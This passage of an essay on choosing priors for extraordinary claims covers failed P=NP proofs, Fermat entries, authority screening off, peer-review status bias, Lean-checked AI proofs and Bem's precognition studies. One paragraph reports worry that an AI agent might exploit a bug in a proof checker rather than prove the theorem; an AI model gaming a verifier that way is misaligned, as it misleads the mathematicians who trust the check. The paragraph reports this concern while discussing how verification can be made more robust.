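The list is also incomplete. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *P = NP?*, reported 43 papers on it that November, so Woeginger added 73 in less than eight years, or about nine a year. The computer scientist Richard Lipton (2014), in *In praise of PNP proofs*, confirms that claimed proofs arrive at about that rate. They kept arriving after Woeginger stopped updating the list in 2016. Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man Who Claimed To Solve* covers a proof that Norbert Blum, a researcher in Bonn, announced in 2017 and soon withdrew. But nine more failures a year since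 2016 would lower the rule's probability only to about 1 in 210.

Counting years instead of papers gives a lower figure. Stephen Cook posed the problem in 1971, so by 2026 it had gone unsolved for 55 years. By Laplace's rule, the chance of a solution in the following year is 1/57. If nine papers claim one that year and at most one is right, the average paper's chance is at most about 1 in 500. If the solution also has only a 5% chance of coming from the kind of person who usually sends in these papers, a typical paper's chance is about 1 in 10,000. The 5% is a guess, but it shows how much the estimate depends on information that the count leaves out.

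Specialists have a lot of this information. In Computational Complexity's *Has anything interesting ever come out of a claimed proof that P=NP* (2015), a complexity theorist recalls thinking, when young, that each new proof of P=NP might be right. Reviewing a terrible one for a conference began to change that, and the theorist is now "sure" that any new one fails. An earlier post on the same blog, Computational Complexity (2009), says a paper claiming P≠NP should begin by explaining how it gets around the known barriers, which are theorems showing that whole families of methods can't settle the question. A paper that uses one of those methods can't succeed, even if few people have tried that method.

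### Entries for the Wolfskehl prize

The count of claimed proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem includes a success. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that $x^n+y^n=z^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. On 27 June 1908, the Göttingen Academy of Sciences announced a prize of 100,000 marks, left in Paul Wolfskehl's will, for a proof, and thousands of people sent in attempts, according to MacTutor's *27th June*. Times Higher Education reports that more than 620 people claimed a proof within the first year. In 1997, Andrew Wiles collected the prize for his proof.

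If there were 5,000 entries, which is a guess, the success rate was 1 in 5,000. The prize probably lowered that rate, because it encouraged many people who had no chance of finding a proof. Anyone using the count also has to decide when to stop counting. The science writer Simon Singh reports in *The Wolfskehl Prize* that the academy was still receiving one or two letters a week after the award. Amateurs kept looking for a simpler proof because Wiles's is too complicated to be the one Fermat had in mind.

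Wiles was also very different from a typical entrant. He was a professional number theorist who spent eight years on the crucial part of the proof and used many of the most important ideas of the previous four decades. This suggests using a narrower class of professional mathematicians, but they also get proofs wrong. Ferdinand Lindemann, famous for a proof about the number π, published four attempts at Fermat's theorem between 1901 and 1909, all of them wrong. Wiles's own first announcement, in June 1993, contained an error that took until September 1994 to fix. In a strict count, that announcement would be a failure, but anyone who had dismissed it would have missed the solution.

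Counting earlier failures becomes unnecessary once a claim is proved impossible, as Lindemann's earlier success shows. For centuries, people had tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1828 the Prussian education ministry assigned the mathematician August Crelle to review their solutions. Someone who counted the failures then would have given the next solution a small chance of being correct. Lindemann's 1882 proof about π showed that the construction is impossible, so the chance had always been zero.

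Suppose inventors have built 1,000 devices meant to produce more energy than they use, and none has worked. Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 1,002 chance of working. The real chance is far lower, because conservation of energy, though not a mathematical theorem, is supported by much more evidence than these failures.

### How often established science is overturned

A proof that P differs from NP would confirm what most computer scientists already believe, just as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem confirmed what most mathematicians believed. An extraordinary claim, however, can be true only if well-tested science is wrong, so its probability also depends on how often such science turns out to be wrong.

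The philosopher Peter Vickers argues in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) that scientific claims are hardly ever overturned once nearly all scientists agree on them. His test is whether at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call a claim an established fact, in a community that is large, international and diverse in outlook. He argues that no claim in history has clearly passed this test and later been overturned.

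The record in medicine seems very different. In *A Decade of Reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found that the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

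The two results are compatible because they concern different classes. Many of the reversed practices were established but not well tested. Doctors had adopted them because they seemed reasonable or had done well in weak studies. The 40% also isn't a rate for medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to run a trial of a practice they already doubt, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. The figure is still a useful warning that "doctors have always done this" is weak evidence. Someone who claims that a common operation doesn't help patients is not making an extraordinary claim.

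Vickers's class is a better match for the energy device, but its cases are hard to count. Nobody polled scientists in 1850, so historians have to reconstruct how widely they agreed. Because historians already know which theories failed, they could easily decide that agreement about a failed theory was never strong enough to count. For example, Vickers argues that geologists' opposition to continental drift never reached the level of worldwide agreement his test requires. He may be right, but others could classify the case differently. Even 100 clear cases with no reversals would only lower the probability of a reversal to 1 in 102 under Laplace's rule.

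Vickers is more cautious about fundamental physics, where quite different theories can fit the same evidence. This caution gives only limited support to the energy device. When Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, it kept nearly all of Newton's predictions for ordinary speeds and weak gravity, and engineers still use them. Physicists may one day replace the theory behind the conservation of energy too, but the new theory would have to agree with what they have already measured in workshops and power stations.

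A rival theory's chance of being right can also be much lower than the rate at which established ideas fall, because a critic can be right that a field is mistaken and still propose the wrong replacement. Suppose that one established idea in 100 is wrong, and that each idea attracts 50 rival theories, at most one of which can be right. The average rival then has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of being right.

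### Remembering the rebels who were right

People often estimate these rates from memory, which gives much higher numbers. Most educated people can name several scientists who turned out to be right after their colleagues mocked them, but hardly anyone can name the people on Woeginger's list.

Suppose 10,000 people challenge established science and 10 of them are right. Historians write about 9 of those 10, but about only 1 in 1,000 of the others. A reader of history will then meet 9 rebels who were right and about 10 who were wrong, and may conclude that rebels are right nearly half the time. The true rate is 1 in 1,000. In odds form,

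$$\text{odds among the remembered}=\text{true odds}\times\frac{P(\text{remembered}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{remembered}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

In this example, being right makes someone 900 times as likely to be remembered. To recover the true odds, the reader would have to divide by 900, but nobody knows the real figure.

*Can amateurs solve PNP* (Lipton 2010) lists amateurs whom mathematicians still remember, including Oliver Heaviside and William Shanks. In the 1880s, Heaviside invented a method for solving certain equations. Professionals disliked the liberties he took, but the method gave correct answers, and Thomas Bromwich later justified it. Shanks published 707 digits of π in 1873, although only the first 527 were right. These examples show that amateurs can contribute to mathematics but, like Hanson's list of resisted claims, they don't show how often this happens.

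Selection can also make the success rate look too low. In 1950, a count of rebels would have listed Wegener as a failure. If the class includes recent claims, better evidence may later support some that now look false. Using older claims reduces this problem, but the people who made them worked with different methods and faced different competition, so their success rate may no longer apply.

The best protection is to choose the class before looking at the results, and to include everyone who meets the definition. Woeginger's list comes close, because people got onto it by claiming a proof rather than by becoming famous. An editor could do the same by taking every manuscript from one year that claimed to refute a law of physics and finding out what happened to each.

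### Iranzo's rule

Most scientific theories don't succeed or fail as clearly as a proof, which is a problem for Salmon's view of priors as success rates. Iranzo avoids having to call each theory a success or failure by averaging probabilities instead. The rule sorts past hypotheses into those that have the qualities scientists now look for, such as simplicity, explanatory power and agreement with accepted knowledge, and those that don't. The prior of a new hypothesis is the average probability, on all the evidence available today, of the past hypotheses in its group:

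$$P(h)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{h_i\in L}P(h_i\mid E)$$

Here $L$ is the group and $E$ is today's evidence. If a group contained five past hypotheses, with present probabilities of 95%, 30%, 4%, 1% and 0%, the prior for a sixth would be their average, 26%. Counting only those more likely true than false would give 20%.

Iranzo considered comparing the groups by how many of their hypotheses have a probability above one half, but decided that an average is safer. Suppose one group has six hypotheses at 60% and four at zero, and another has ten at 45%. The first group has more hypotheses above one half, but its average is 36%, so a new member of the second group deserves the higher prior.

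One objection is that the rule leads to a regress, because calculating the present probability of an old hypothesis requires a prior for that hypothesis, which would have to come from still older ones. Iranzo replies that the first scientists could start from standards that had worked in practical crafts. This explains how people might have begun sensibly, but it doesn't supply the numerical priors the calculation needs.

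Another objection concerns completely new hypotheses. Iranzo answers that the rule compares hypotheses by their general qualities, not their subject matter. Nobody before Einstein had explained gravity by the geometry of space and time, but physicists could still judge his theory by its simplicity and explanatory power. A hypothesis that openly clashes with the accepted standards belongs in the weaker group. If many such hypotheses later did well, scientists would have reason to change the standards.

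The rule would put the energy device in the weaker group, because the device conflicts with accepted physics. But that group also contains clumsy theories that break no laws, and some of them have done fairly well, so the group's average would be far too high for the device. Iranzo admits that two groups are probably too few and that the standards may differ between fields. A group for hypotheses that contradict a conservation law would suit the device much better. To apply the rule to that group, someone would need a representative sample of such hypotheses, including forgotten ones, and nobody has collected one.

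## How much the author's name matters once the work can be checked

A reasoner needs a starting probability only until someone looks at the evidence. Suppose the hobbyist and the physicist each publish a circuit diagram and meter readings for the same energy device, and an engineer who knows power measurement checks both sets of documents. Before the check, the physicist's announcement had a likelihood ratio of 50 and the hobbyist's had one of 2. If the two sets are identical, should the engineer still give the physicist's announcement 25 times as much weight?

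### Screening off

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes two pairs of speakers. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving an argument. A listener named Arthur assigns Barry's claim a probability of 90% and Charles's 10%. In the second pair, David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics. David gives a detailed explanation with references, while Ernie's argument depends on leaps of faith, and Arthur again assigns David's claim 90% and Ernie's 10%.

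The numbers match, but further information changes them differently. Barry keeps at best a minor advantage over Charles if both go on to present equally good technical cases and the references check out, while David keeps a large advantage over Ernie if the two turn out to have the same credentials.

In Yudkowsky's causal explanation, a true claim tends to have good arguments for it, and experts believe it because they have seen those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore indirect evidence that good arguments exist, and someone who already has the arguments doesn't need it. Knowing one piece of evidence can make another irrelevant in this way, which is called *screening off*. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the probability of a slippery sidewalk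 at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change that figure.

For a claim and its author, the condition is

$$P(\text{claim}\mid\text{argument, author})=P(\text{claim}\mid\text{argument})$$

In odds form, the author's name has a likelihood ratio of 1 once the argument is known. An engineer in this position should go back to the intrinsic odds and multiply them by the likelihood ratio for the documents. Also multiplying by the physicist's 50 would count the same evidence twice, because the 50 was a substitute for evidence that the engineer has now seen.

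A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that one could rearrange a few words and argue equally well that authority screens off evidence. The reversal fails because arguments change what experts believe, but an expert's belief doesn't make an argument any better. But the objection is right about readers who can't follow the argument. If someone with no training finds an explanation impressive, and a competent engineer has read it and found a mistake, the untrained reader's impression adds almost nothing to the engineer's verdict.

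### What the documents leave out

Yudkowsky accepts that authority never becomes completely irrelevant. A leading expert is more likely to know about any evidence on the other side, and judging a step in an argument may take decades of experience. He would trust a statement about Bayesian probability slightly more from Jaynes than from himself. But he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and the algebra was enough to show that Jaynes was wrong.

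Robin Hanson replied that complete technical cases, presented to people who can understand them, are rare. The arguments people publish are often only a small part of what convinced them.

The author's name can still matter when readers don't know how many tests went unreported. Suppose that a working device always shows a surplus, and a useless one shows a false surplus in one careful test out of 100. An inventor who runs 100 tests on a useless device and publishes only the best has a 63% chance of having a surplus to publish ($1-0.99^{100}$). If 1% of physicists and half of hobbyists would do this, and the rest would run one test, a published surplus has a likelihood ratio of about 62 from a physicist and 3 from a hobbyist. The physicist's name therefore raises the ratio by a factor of about 20, even if the two reports are word for word the same. If both inventors can prove that they ran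 only one test, for example by registering it in advance with someone else, the ratio is 100 for either of them, regardless of the name.

The condition also fails when readers can't judge the argument. Suppose a lay reader finds 90% of sound technical arguments convincing, but also 60% of unsound ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. For a specialist who is convinced by 90% of sound arguments but only 5% of unsound ones, the ratio is 18. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends people who decline to act on arguments they can't refute. He has never heard a coherent refutation of certain strange philosophical arguments, such as the one that we probably live in a simulation, but he has also never met anyone who fully accepts them. Declining to act seems sensible for readers who know from experience that bad arguments often convince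 them.

Many readers misjudge how well they can evaluate an argument. One reply to Yudkowsky's post, written 17 years later, points out that the audiences of popular cranks wrongly think they understand the technical points. Yudkowsky had told Hanson that people usually trust authority too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments. Both can be true of different readers. Yudkowsky made an exception for global warming, where there are so many observations that someone checking them alone would do even worse than someone choosing which authority to trust.

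### One manuscript, two names

Journal reviewers should be able to judge arguments in their own field, so an author's name ought to matter little to them. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42.

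The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The main comparison uses 313 reviews by people whose invitation named no author. The manuscript they then received showed only Smith's name, only Inoua's name, or neither.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
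| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

The reviewers also gave higher ratings under Smith's name, and lower ones under Inoua's, when asked whether the data supported the conclusions, a question they could have answered from the manuscript.

Huber and colleagues call the effect status bias and compare it to the halo effect, in which a good first impression raises every later rating. They doubt that friendship explains it, since few reviewers would have known Smith personally. Flattery would have been pointless because the reviews were anonymous.

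The reviewers may have been justified in considering the name, since it could be evidence about things a manuscript doesn't show, such as how carefully the authors checked their data. The experiment can't rule this out. Every reviewer read the same paper, so we can tell that the name changed the verdicts, but not how much better papers by famous economists usually are.

The size of the effect is still hard to justify. Compared with Inoua's name, Smith's multiplied the odds of avoiding a recommendation to reject by 6.5. If reviewers' opinions of the paper follow a bell curve, replacing Inoua's name with Smith's moved its center by about 1.15 standard deviations, more than reviewers typically differ from the average opinion. By Dougherty and Horne's most favorable figure, 5,000 extra citations multiplied the odds of replication by only 1.28. The comparison is rough because replication and publication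 are different outcomes, but nothing in the replication data suggests that fame deserves so much weight.

Reviewers who rely on the name also cause double counting. An editor usually knows who wrote a paper and wants reviewers to add something new. If the name justifies a factor of 2, and the editor and two reviewers each apply it, the combined factor is 8.

The experiment used only one paper, and the gap in fame between its two authors was extreme. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* looked at subtler signals in abstracts and found much less bias. Hiding names may not work well as a remedy if it is optional. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* covers 156,015 submissions to 57 journals of IOP Publishing, which began encouraging authors to remove their names. Prestigious first authors were less likely to do so. Reviewers who notice this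 could take a missing name as a hint that the author is little known.

### The same nonsense from a scientist and a guru

*The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that gave participants no argument to assess. The researchers showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two obscure, meaningless statements, one beside a photograph of a scientist in front of a chalkboard and the other beside a photograph of a spiritual guru in front of stars.

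Participants rated the scientist's nonsense statement as more credible than the guru's in every country, by an average of 0.70 points on a seven-point scale. Religious people also favored the scientist, but by a smaller margin. About 76% of participants rated the scientist's statement at or above the midpoint, compared with 55% for the guru's. Participants also spent slightly longer on the scientist's statement, with a median of 28.3 seconds against 27.0, but didn't remember its words any better.

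Hoogeveen and colleagues don't think this shows simple gullibility. Participants may have chosen the midpoint to mean "I can't tell", and they gained nothing by being accurate. The researchers argue that when people can't judge whether a claim is plausible, it is rational to withhold judgment or to go by what they know about the source. Scientists have often been right about things that sound absurd at first, such as preventing a disease by injecting a virus.

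That is a good defense of preferring the scientist, because an incomprehensible sentence is more likely to mean something if it comes from a physicist. It is a weaker defense of rating the nonsense well above the midpoint, since participants who did so apparently mistook their failure to understand it for a sign of depth. The participants couldn't follow the argument, so for them the name was still evidence. Huber's reviewers had much less excuse for relying on the name, because they had a real paper and the training to assess it.

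### Crackpot checklists

Many readers look for features that wrong papers tend to share, which is quicker than checking the argument and takes more into account than the author's name. The mathematical physicist John Baez's Crackpot Index gives 5 points for each word in capital letters, 40 for comparing oneself to Galileo, and 50 for a revolutionary theory that makes no testable predictions. In his Alternative Science Respectability Checklist, the physicist Sean Carroll asks authors to learn the basics of the field, confront the main objections from established science, and present the discovery clearly and completely. The first sign in the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* is that the authors didn't use TeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use. Later signs include a method that conflicts with a known impossibility theorem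 and one that would also prove something false.

The participant in *Anyone with the medical knowledge to evaluate an extraordinary claim?* who recommended these lists thought that superficial features often provide "great Bayesian evidence". They can, but the lists mix two kinds of feature. Capital letters and odd typesetting are evidence about the author's training, so a reader who has already lowered the odds because the author is a hobbyist should mostly ignore them, and one who has checked the whole argument should ignore them completely. A conflict with an impossibility theorem is a flaw in the argument, so finding one is part of checking it.

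Aaronson estimated that the TeX test catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. If 2% of correct ones would also fail it, failing divides the odds that a paper is correct by 30, and passing multiplies them by about 2.5. But a language model can now typeset a paper for anyone. If only 5% of wrong papers still fail the test, failing divides the odds by just 2.5, and passing multiplies them by 1.03. The test for impossibility theorems should stay useful longer, because better writing doesn't make a method work. But an author can ask a model to mention the theorem, so readers will have to check that the theorem doesn't rule out the paper's method.

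People who evaluate researchers have noticed this change. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) writes that AI makes it easier to prove theorems and write them up. He adds that many recommendation letters now seem to be machine-written, which makes them less informative. Authors often disclose how they used AI, but he expects the disclosures to be worded strategically once hiring committees start relying on them. These observations fit the arithmetic, but they are one computer scientist's impressions, not measurements.

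Bad writing may also have become a weaker sign of bad mathematics. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow discusses complaints that the 712 papers OpenAI released that October were badly written. He recalls that early versions of important human proofs were often hard to read too. As a student, for example, he spent many hours decoding Johan Håstad's handwritten manuscript of the switching lemma, a well-known result in complexity theory.

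Readers also use publication in a journal as a shortcut, and it can fail badly. In 2025, *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a claimed proof that P doesn't equal NP. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that its argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for the problem it considers. Computational Complexity (2025) quotes a paragraph calling the publication "a complete embarrassment" to the journal, and links to a reply from the paper's authors. Readers who can follow Allender and Williams's objection no longer need to rely on anyone's reputation, including the journal's.

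### Atiyah and Zhang

Mathematics is the field where checking the work comes closest to making the author's name irrelevant, because a written proof has no hidden data. If every step is valid, the theorem is true no matter who wrote the proof.

In September 2018, Michael Atiyah announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the interesting zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers lie on one line. Atiyah was 89 and had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, so his credentials could hardly have been better. The proof was a few pages long and depended on a function from his attempt to derive a physical constant. Specialists soon objected that the proof used hardly any property specific to the function in the hypothesis, and they didn't accept it.

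Yitang Zhang was a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who had published very few papers. In April 2013 he sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had proved this for any fixed number before. The referees checked it, and the journal accepted it within about five weeks.

Someone choosing by name alone would reasonably have preferred Atiyah's proof to Zhang's. Aaronson's signs would have favored Zhang, who built on recent work by specialists and explained what he had added, whereas Atiyah's methods looked too weak for the problem. Most number theorists also expected Zhang's result, since they already believed the stronger claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by only 2.

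Once the work can be checked, a bad record becomes irrelevant, just as a good one does. Live in the Future (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Seven months later, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The earlier announcement gave skeptics a fair reason to doubt this one, but mathematicians, including Bloom, examined the proof and wrote a companion paper supporting it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that OpenAI had solicited that paper. This would be a concern if only those mathematicians could see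 the proof, but other experts could read it too.

### Proofs checked by computer

Reading a proof can take an expert months, so even mathematicians rely on authors' names. Fortnow assumes that a new proof is wrong until he is convinced otherwise. But he gave up on fully understanding some famous results, and writes that "sometimes you have to trust the authors" and other people who have read the paper.

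A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a version checked in the proof assistant Lean. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. It said that any method for solving 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of variables and $c$ is some fixed positive number. OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly

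$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, and this exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$.

Computer scientists had based many other results on the hypothesis, so its failure was a shock. Yet two days later, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that he hasn't verified the proof but that it is safe to assume the hypothesis is "toast". By then Anthropic had released its own paper, and two other researchers had posted simpler proofs. Henry Yuen reacted similarly to a machine-written proof that improved on his own theorem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the proof is correct, partly because it supposedly has a Lean version, although he will need time to digest it.

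A computer can also verify a proof of the wrong statement, so someone has to read the statement that was proved. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. He also calculated that the algorithm achieving the main bound just runs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. The refutation contradicts nothing that programmers had observed, so it is much less extraordinary than a working energy device.

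On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that, unlike most claimed proofs of the hypothesis, this one came from a serious number theorist and in a form that a computer could check.

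According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers made four checks within a day. They confirmed that:

- the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct
- the code compiles, which dozens of people reported
- the code proves that statement and not a similar one, according to two separate comparison tools
- several independent proof checkers accept the proof

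These checks outweigh Alpöge's name but don't make it irrelevant, because a check can go wrong and a report of success isn't the proof itself. Suppose a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 from a stranger and 1 to 100 from an expert, and that a false proof would pass all the checks one time in 10 million. After passing, the odds are 1,000 to 1 for the stranger and 100,000 to 1 for the expert. The odds still differ by a factor of a hundred, but the probabilities that the proof is correct are 99.9% and 99.999%.

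On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by hand in the ordinary way. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's draft within hours. The machines that have made convincing papers easier to write also help readers find some mistakes.

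The figure of one in 10 million depends on the reliability of the checking programs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in the number of bugs people found in Lean's core checker and other checkers, because AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner hasn't seen one try this without being told to. Lean's developers now encourage many separate checkers. One of those used on Alpöge's proof, created by Breitner, comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. As with experts, adding more checkers doesn't help if they share a flaw.

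The energy device can't be checked this way. A computer could verify every calculation in the hobbyist's log, but not that the hobbyist connected the meter correctly or recorded every run.

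## Choosing numbers that can be defended

A computer can't tell us whether the hobbyist's energy device works, so anyone judging it still needs a prior. One objection is that the number will be arbitrary. For example, in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) gave precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events, a prior of $10^{-20}$. They chose the figure only to illustrate a calculation and didn't argue for it over $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-40}$.

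The choice of prior can decide the outcome. Bem, Utts and Johnson point out in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that an extreme skeptic can always pick a prior so low that no realistic evidence could overcome it. They also quote a reviewer who doubted that a whole field could ever agree on its priors. Several methods make the choice less arbitrary, but none gives a single correct number.

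### Ranges in powers of ten

One method is to take the lowest and highest priors that a well-informed person could defend, and check whether the conclusion changes between them. Suppose the range for the hobbyist's device, ignoring who announced it, is $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-6}$, and the announcement has a likelihood ratio between 1 and 10. After the announcement, the probability that the device works is between $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-5}$. Even at the top of this range, the device almost certainly doesn't work, so there is little reason to argue about the exact figure.

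A range can also show that the conclusion does depend on the prior. For a claimed room-temperature superconductor, one reader might start at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 10. If the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 50, the first reader ends at 0.5% and the second at 85%. They would need to narrow the range before concluding anything, perhaps by counting how many earlier announcements of this kind failed.

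The upper end of a range usually matters much more than the lower end. Suppose someone gives equal weight to every power of ten from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-4}$, and then has to act on a single number. The average is

$$\frac{10^{-4}-10^{-20}}{\ln\left(10^{16}\right)}\approx 2.7\times 10^{-6}$$

The middle of the range is $10^{-12}$, but the average is more than two million times higher because nearly all of it comes from the top of the range. Extending the bottom to $10^{-40}$ would only cut the average by about half, while raising the top to $10^{-2}$ would make it about 90 times larger. Someone who spreads their belief this widely is therefore making a claim about the upper end, even though they may feel they are being modest.

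Treating every possible effect size as equally likely isn't neutral, because it can make weak evidence look strong. The statistician Andrew Gelman cites a survey in which 56% of the most attractive parents' children were girls, compared with 48% of other parents' children. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the P value was about 0.2, which is very weak evidence. Yet if every size of difference is equally likely beforehand, the data give a 90% probability that attractive parents have more daughters. Known influences on the sex ratio, such as the mother's age, change the share of girls by less than half a percentage point. A prior that reflects this lowers the probability to about 60%, which Gelman finds much more believable.

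### When evidence swamps the prior

A common reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that priors stop mattering once there is enough evidence. Suppose a believer gives a claim 1 chance in 100 and a skeptic gives it 1 in 10 billion. Four independent experiments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, multiply the odds by $10^{12}$. The odds in favor become about 10 billion to 1 for the believer and 100 to 1 for the skeptic. Their odds still differ by the same factor, but both are now at least 99% sure. Philosophers call this the *swamping* of priors.

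As Salmon noted, evidence brings the skeptic and the believer closer to agreement only if they agree on the likelihoods. Suppose the skeptic thinks there is a 1% chance that all four experiments share a flaw that would produce these results. For the skeptic, the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 100, so the odds can't rise above 1 to 100 million. If the believer sees no such flaw, more experiments of the same kind will make the believer surer but barely change the skeptic's odds.

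Disagreements like this are hard to settle because the denominator of the likelihood ratio covers every way the claim could be false. That includes the catch-all hypothesis, and it is hard to say how probable the evidence would be under an explanation nobody has thought of.

A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that researchers report only the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own priors. This is good practice, but the likelihood ratio can depend on debatable assumptions too, as the dispute over precognition showed.

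### Working backward from the evidence

Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, trace another approach to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed using Bayes's theorem in reverse. Instead of choosing a prior first, we calculate the prior that would make the evidence convincing, then ask whether anyone could reasonably hold it:

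prior odds needed = odds wanted ÷ likelihood ratio

In Good's example, a person tries to guess random digits from 0 to 9. If extrasensory perception would make every guess correct, $n$ correct guesses in a row have a likelihood ratio of $10^n$ in its favor. After three correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds on extrasensory perception were below 1 to 1,000 can still think luck is the better explanation. After twenty, that requires prior odds below 1 to $10^{20}$.

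Good called this the *device of imaginary results*, and people can use it to find their own priors. Someone who would be undecided after six correct digits has a prior of about one in a million. Someone whose prior really is $10^{-20}$ would still think extrasensory perception unlikely after nineteen correct digits. In practice, most people would suspect a trick long before then, as Jaynes did with telepathy. To find their prior for extrasensory perception alone, they would have to imagine a test on which nobody could cheat, which is difficult.

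Some statisticians have called the reversal cheating, because a person could choose whichever prior gives the conclusion they want. Held and colleagues deny that it has to be used this way. Their main example combines seven trials of steroids for patients hospitalized with COVID-19, in which the drugs lowered the odds of death by about a third. By their method, a skeptic could remain unconvinced only if they had been 95% sure beforehand that steroids change the odds of death by no more than about 13% in either direction. Doctors can compare that belief with what they know about similar treatments, which is easier than choosing a prior from scratch.

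### Bem's precognition experiments

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments on precognition with more than 1,000 participants. In the first, 100 people guessed whether a picture would appear on the left or the right of a computer screen. They were right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Eight of the nine experiments had statistically significant results.

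Wagenmakers and colleagues gave two main reasons for a low prior: no known process in the brain could detect the future, and casinos make a profit. They calculated that a roulette player with Bem's success rate, starting with €100 and betting €10 at a time on red or black, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching €1 million before going broke. Casinos' profits are therefore good evidence against a widespread, general ability of this size. They are weaker evidence against an ability that works only for erotic pictures, and neither reason comes close to justifying a prior as low as $10^{-20}$. With that prior, even a flawless experiment with a likelihood ratio of 19 would leave the probability at $1.9\times10^{-19}$.

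They also calculated a Bayes factor for each experiment and found mostly weak evidence, some of it against precognition. This calculation requires an assumption about how large the effects would be if precognition were real, and Bem, Utts and Johnson objected to the one Wagenmakers and colleagues chose. It put a 57% chance on effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations, although effects in psychology are typically between 0.2 and 0.3. Assuming large effects lowers the Bayes factor in favor of precognition when the data show small ones.

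Bem and colleagues assumed instead that any real effect had a 90% chance of being no larger than 0.5. Multiplying the Bayes factors of the nine experiments then gives 13,669, in favor of precognition, whereas the original assumption gives 0.632, slightly against it. The same data therefore gave results that differed by a factor of more than 20,000, before anyone had chosen a prior for precognition itself. A wide spread of possible effects made weak data look too convincing in Gelman's example, but here it made the data look weaker because the competing hypothesis was an effect of exactly zero.

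According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers and colleagues maintained in a rejoinder that their arguments still held. They had already tried other assumptions and reached the same conclusion. Bem and colleagues objected that all of these assumptions were too wide, and that a narrower version of the same curve gives a combined Bayes factor of 1,964.

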